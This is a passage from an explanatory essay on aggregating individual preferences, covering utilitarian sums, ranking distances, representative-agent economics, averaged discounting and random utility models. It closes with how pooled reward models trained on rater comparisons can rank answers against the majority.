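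Otherwise, in the twins' case, a utilitarian who adds up desires must overrule both twins or give up expected utility theory. Each twin prefers 45 pounds for certain to an even chance of 100, so both would rather have 45 pounds each than toss a coin for 100. The total is 0.9 if each gets 45 pounds, and 1 if either twin gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Both results of the toss are therefore better than 45 pounds each, so by expected utility theory the toss is better too, contrary to both twins' preferences.

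This is a strong argument against holding all of these commitments at once, but it doesn't show which one to drop. Someone who thinks well-being is what matters and caution is merely a feature of how people choose may be willing to overrule the twins.

Greaves defends Harsanyi in a different way. Suppose a removal team is carrying cubic packages, and someone asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until we decide whether "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. Greaves thinks that "well-being", as people used it before decision theory, was unclear in a similar way. It was clear enough which lives were better, and even that 100 dollars helps someone very poor more than someone who is comfortable, but the word's meaning didn't settle exactly how large the differences were. Harsanyi could therefore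 make the word more precise by tying it to gambles. On this view, there is no further fact about well-being that Sen and Weymark could accuse him of missing.

Greaves's argument depends on there being no rival scale. She considers three candidates: counting noticeable steps of happiness, measuring whatever physical quantity in the brain underlies happiness, and adding up the value of separate parts of life such as health and housing. The last works only if the value of each part doesn't depend on the others, which she thinks implausible. But direct judgements of strength of preference, like those of the students in Cachan, also give a scale. If such judgements prove reliable, the question of whether Tom's caution belongs in a measure of his well-being is more meaningful than Greaves allows.

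### Comparing whole rankings

Someone who distrusts these sums could avoid utilities and look for a group ranking as close as possible to everyone's own. This requires a measure of how far apart two rankings are. The usual one, Kendall's tau distance, counts the pairs of options they put in opposite orders.

*Measuring Differences of Opinion* (Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho, 2025) gives the example of a manager who ranks three job candidates a, b, c, when a colleague would have ranked them b, c, a. The manager and the colleague disagree about two pairs, a with b and a with c. If the manager had ranked them b, a, c, the two would have disagreed only about a and c, so we might expect the colleague to mind less.

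But some disagreements matter more than others. Nana Noumi and colleagues work out how a person would rank all possible rankings, given three conditions:

- **Independence.** A disagreement about a pair counts the same whatever else the rankings agree or disagree about.
- **Disagreement aversion.** If one ranking has all the disagreements of another and some more, the person likes it less.
- **Symmetry.** The person judges disagreements of the same type about the same pair equally.

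Under these conditions, the distance is a sum in which each type of disagreement has its own weight, and Kendall's distance is a special case. Suppose the colleague cares five times as much about the order of b and c as about the order of any other pair. The manager's ranking a, b, c then has a distance of 2, while c, b, a has a distance of 5, although it gets only one pair wrong. The framework also covers people who can't compare some options or whose preferences go in a circle. Nana Noumi and colleagues use it to find when people will report their rankings truthfully.

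Choosing the closest ranking doesn't always settle a dispute. Each of the hiring committee's three rankings of Smith, Jones and Brown has a total distance of 4 from the members' rankings, and each of the other three possible rankings has a total of 5, so the method replaces the cycle with a three-way tie. The method also still requires comparing people, because adding up unweighted distances assumes that a disagreement about Smith and Jones matters equally to every member. If members assign their own weights to disagreements, we need a common unit for those weights.

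### One consumer for a whole economy

Economists who want to predict what a group will do, without judging what is best for it, often imagine a single "representative agent" who has the group's total income and buys what the group buys. This requires total purchases to depend only on prices and total income, not on who has the money.

Suppose Rosa always spends half her income on bread and Nadia spends a fifth of hers. With 60 pounds each, they spend 30 + 12 = 42 pounds on bread. If 20 pounds moves from Nadia to Rosa, they spend 40 + 8 = 48 pounds. A single consumer with a fixed utility function would not change their spending on bread in this case, because prices and total income are the same as before.

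The economist W. M. Gorman found the condition that rules such cases out. At any given prices, each person's spending on each good must rise with income in a straight line, with the same slope for everyone. If everybody spends 20p of an extra pound on bread, total spending on bread is the same whoever gets the pound. People with the same income may still spend different amounts on bread, but they must all divide extra income among goods in the same way. Studies of household budgets have generally found that people don't meet this condition.

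A weaker condition, that each person's share of total income stays fixed, is enough for people like Rosa and Nadia, who each divide their budget in the same proportions however rich they are. If each always has half of the total income, together they spend 35% of it on bread, as would one consumer with the utility function x^0.35 y^0.65. If the shares change, this consumer no longer represents them. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, points out that many policies are meant to affect some people more than others, so a consumer who represents the group before a new tax may not represent it afterwards.

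Even a stand-in that always buys exactly what the group buys can be a bad guide to what the group wants. Kirman describes an example by the economist Michael Jerison in which the stand-in prefers one situation to another while everyone it represents prefers the second. We can build a similar example with two people, Ann and Bob, who each receive half of a total income M. Let x be loaves of bread at price p, and let y be the money left for everything else. Ann's utility function is y + 20√x and Bob's is √(xy). Ann buys 100/p² loaves, provided she can afford them, and Bob buys M/(4p). One consumer with income M would buy the same total if the highest utility they could reach was

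(M/2 + 40/p) / p^¼.

Here are two situations:

| | Bread costs £1, each has £100 | Bread costs £2.60, each has £162 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann buys | 100 loaves, £0 left | 14.8 loaves, £123.54 left |
| Ann's utility | 200 | 200.5 |
| Bob buys | 50 loaves, £50 left | 31.2 loaves, £81 left |
| Bob's utility | 50 | 50.2 |
| Stand-in's utility | 140 | 139.7 |

Ann and Bob both prefer the second situation, while the stand-in prefers the first. The differences are small, but rescaling anyone's utility would not reverse them. If the price of bread rises gradually, with just enough extra income to keep the stand-in indifferent, Bob at first buys less bread than Ann. His half of the extra income more than makes up for the higher price, while hers falls short. Later Ann buys less than Bob, so she gains and he loses. Bob gains early, when a pound buys him more, and loses later, when it buys him less. Ann's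 later gains are larger than her earlier losses. Both end up slightly ahead, and they stay ahead even if we then take away a little income, which makes the stand-in prefer the first situation.

So a forecaster could use the stand-in to predict bread sales, but not to decide whether a policy makes people better off. Kirman writes that economists often use it to judge policies in this way.

Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income, total demand can behave in nearly any way that is consistent with people's budgets. Differences between people sometimes make total demand more orderly. If everyone stops buying bread at the same price, total sales collapse at that price, but if people stop at many different prices, sales fall smoothly as the price rises. Jean-Michel Grandmont found a case where tastes are so spread out that total demand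 behaves well even if individuals do nothing more than stay within their budgets. Orderly sales figures are therefore weak evidence that each shopper has a utility function.

A model with a stand-in is also hard to test, because a failed test may show only that the group doesn't behave like one person. Kirman's example is the puzzle of why American spending is much smoother than income. A single consumer following the standard theory of saving would react more strongly to changes in income. But in Richard Clarida's model, people of different ages all follow the theory, and their total spending is about as smooth as actual American spending.

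### Averaging patience

Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that a stand-in with the same kind of preferences as the people it represents exists only under strong restrictions, including when people differ in how they discount the future. Suppose one person values each year's benefits at 0.9 times those of the year before, and another uses a factor of 0.5. We give them equal weight and average:

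| Years from now | Patient person | Impatient person | Average | Average as a share of the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.43 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.063 | 0.36 | 84% |

Each person discounts every year by their own constant factor, but the average discounts the first year heavily and each later year less than the one before. This happens because the impatient person hardly cares about distant years, so the average for those years mostly reflects the patient person's preferences.

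This makes the average inconsistent over time. On average, 10 units of benefit now are worth more than 13 in a year, because 13 × 0.70 is 9.1. But 13 units in four years are worth more than 10 in three, by about 4.7 to 4.3. When the three years have passed and we average again from that date, the 10 units are worth more. The patient person would wait in every case, and the impatient person would never wait. A researcher who fitted a single curve to the group's average answers could conclude that people give special weight to the present, even though neither of these two does.

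A planner could avoid the change of mind by always counting from the original date, but the impatient person would then have less influence each year. After three years, that person's weight would be 0.125 against the other's 0.729, or about 15% of the total.

### Estimating one function from many choices

Researchers who fit a utility function to real choices have to allow for people wavering, as Mosteller and Nogee's participant did between taking a bet and refusing it. In a random utility model, each option's utility gets a random addition on each occasion, and the person chooses whichever option then scores highest. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explain that the form of the model depends on the randomness one assumes. Additions that follow a bell curve give the probit model. Additions that follow a slightly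 lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, give the logit model, in which

probability of choosing a over b = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))).

A utility gap of 0 means that the person chooses option a half the time. Gaps of 1, 2 and 3 raise this to 73%, 88% and 95%. The gaps are therefore measured relative to the randomness in the person's choices, and someone who answers twice as erratically gets gaps half the size. Their relative sizes also depend on the formula. The gap for a 95% chance of choosing a is about 3.0 times the gap for a 73% chance under logit, but about 2.7 times under probit. So this scale, like the one from gambles, is cardinal only relative to a chosen form.

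The trouble with using one function for a group is that disagreement looks just like wavering. Suppose that 75% of the choices in an office are for tea over coffee. The logit model gives tea an advantage of about 1.1. Here are two offices that would produce this result:

| | Everyone wavers | People disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's behaviour | All choose tea 75% of the time | 75% always choose tea, 25% always choose coffee |
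| Chance that a person makes the same choice twice | 62.5% | 100% |
| Tea's share after adding a second, identical coffee | 60% according to logit | 75% |

In the first office everyone slightly prefers tea. In the second everyone has a firm preference, and a quarter would be unhappy if the office stopped buying coffee. The pooled function is the same for both. For the second office, it wrongly predicts that a fifth of the tea drinkers would switch to a new coffee. The coffee drinkers would actually split between the two coffees, and the tea drinkers would stay with tea.

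Pooling can also make typical preferences look weaker than they are. If half of a group has a utility gap of 0 and the other half has a gap of 4, the first half chooses the better option 50% of the time and the second half 98%. The average is 74%, from which a pooled model estimates a gap of about 1.05, although the average gap is 2.

### Letting tastes vary

The remedy is to estimate how tastes are spread across the group as well as what they are on average. A latent class model divides people into a few groups without knowing in advance who belongs to which. The probability of a choice is then

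π₁P₁ + π₂P₂ + …,

where each π is a group's share of the population and each P is the logit probability for that group. Suppose three-quarters of an office choose tea 95% of the time and the rest choose it 15% of the time. Overall, tea still gets 75% of the choices. But if someone has chosen coffee twice, the model can work out that the chance they belong to the second group is 99%:

(0.25 × 0.85²) / (0.25 × 0.85² + 0.75 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.99.

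A mixed logit model lets tastes vary continuously from person to person. In a study of commuting, for example, the researcher might assume that the value travellers place on saving an hour follows a bell curve, and estimate the curve's centre and width. The probability that a traveller chooses the train is then the average of the logit probabilities over this curve.

Both models work best when each person makes several choices. If each person chooses between tea and coffee only once, the researcher cannot tell the wavering office from the divided one. Choices from different menus can help, as the second coffee does, but the results then depend more on whether the researcher has assumed the right form for the randomness. The researcher must also choose the number of groups or the shape of the curve. For example, a bell curve for the value of time implies that some commuters would pay to make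 their journey longer.

### Training language models on comparisons

Companies that train AI language models face the same problem. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to fit a utility function for answers, called a reward model. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual reward model is a pooled logit. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that these techniques closely resemble those used for other preference data.

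When raters disagree, such a model provably ranks answers by their average share of wins, if every pair of answers is compared the same number of times and each answer has its own score. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and answers with higher scores have more predicted wins.

That ranking can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, an average of 60%. B wins only 40% against A but all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%. So B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A. The fitted scores imply that about 58% of raters would choose B over A, but only 40% do. Without C, A would score higher than B, so the result depends on which answers the developer includes. Real reward models score answers that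 weren't in their training data by their resemblance to others, so they only approximately rank answers by average win rate.

The hiring committee's rankings would cause a different error. Each candidate wins two-thirds of the comparisons with one rival and a third with the other, so all three get the same score, and the model predicts an even split for every pair. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe an alternative that takes two options at once and predicts which one people will prefer, without scoring each option. Such a model can represent a cycle, but when preferences are transitive, it needs a lot of data to learn that they are.

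A developer can instead estimate separate utility functions for different groups of raters, as in a latent class model. But the developer must still decide which answer to train for when the groups disagree, and adding their fitted utilities assumes that the units are comparable. If two raters have equally strong preferences, but one answers carefully and the other erratically, the differences between the careful rater's fitted utilities will be larger, and the sum will give that rater's preferences more weight.
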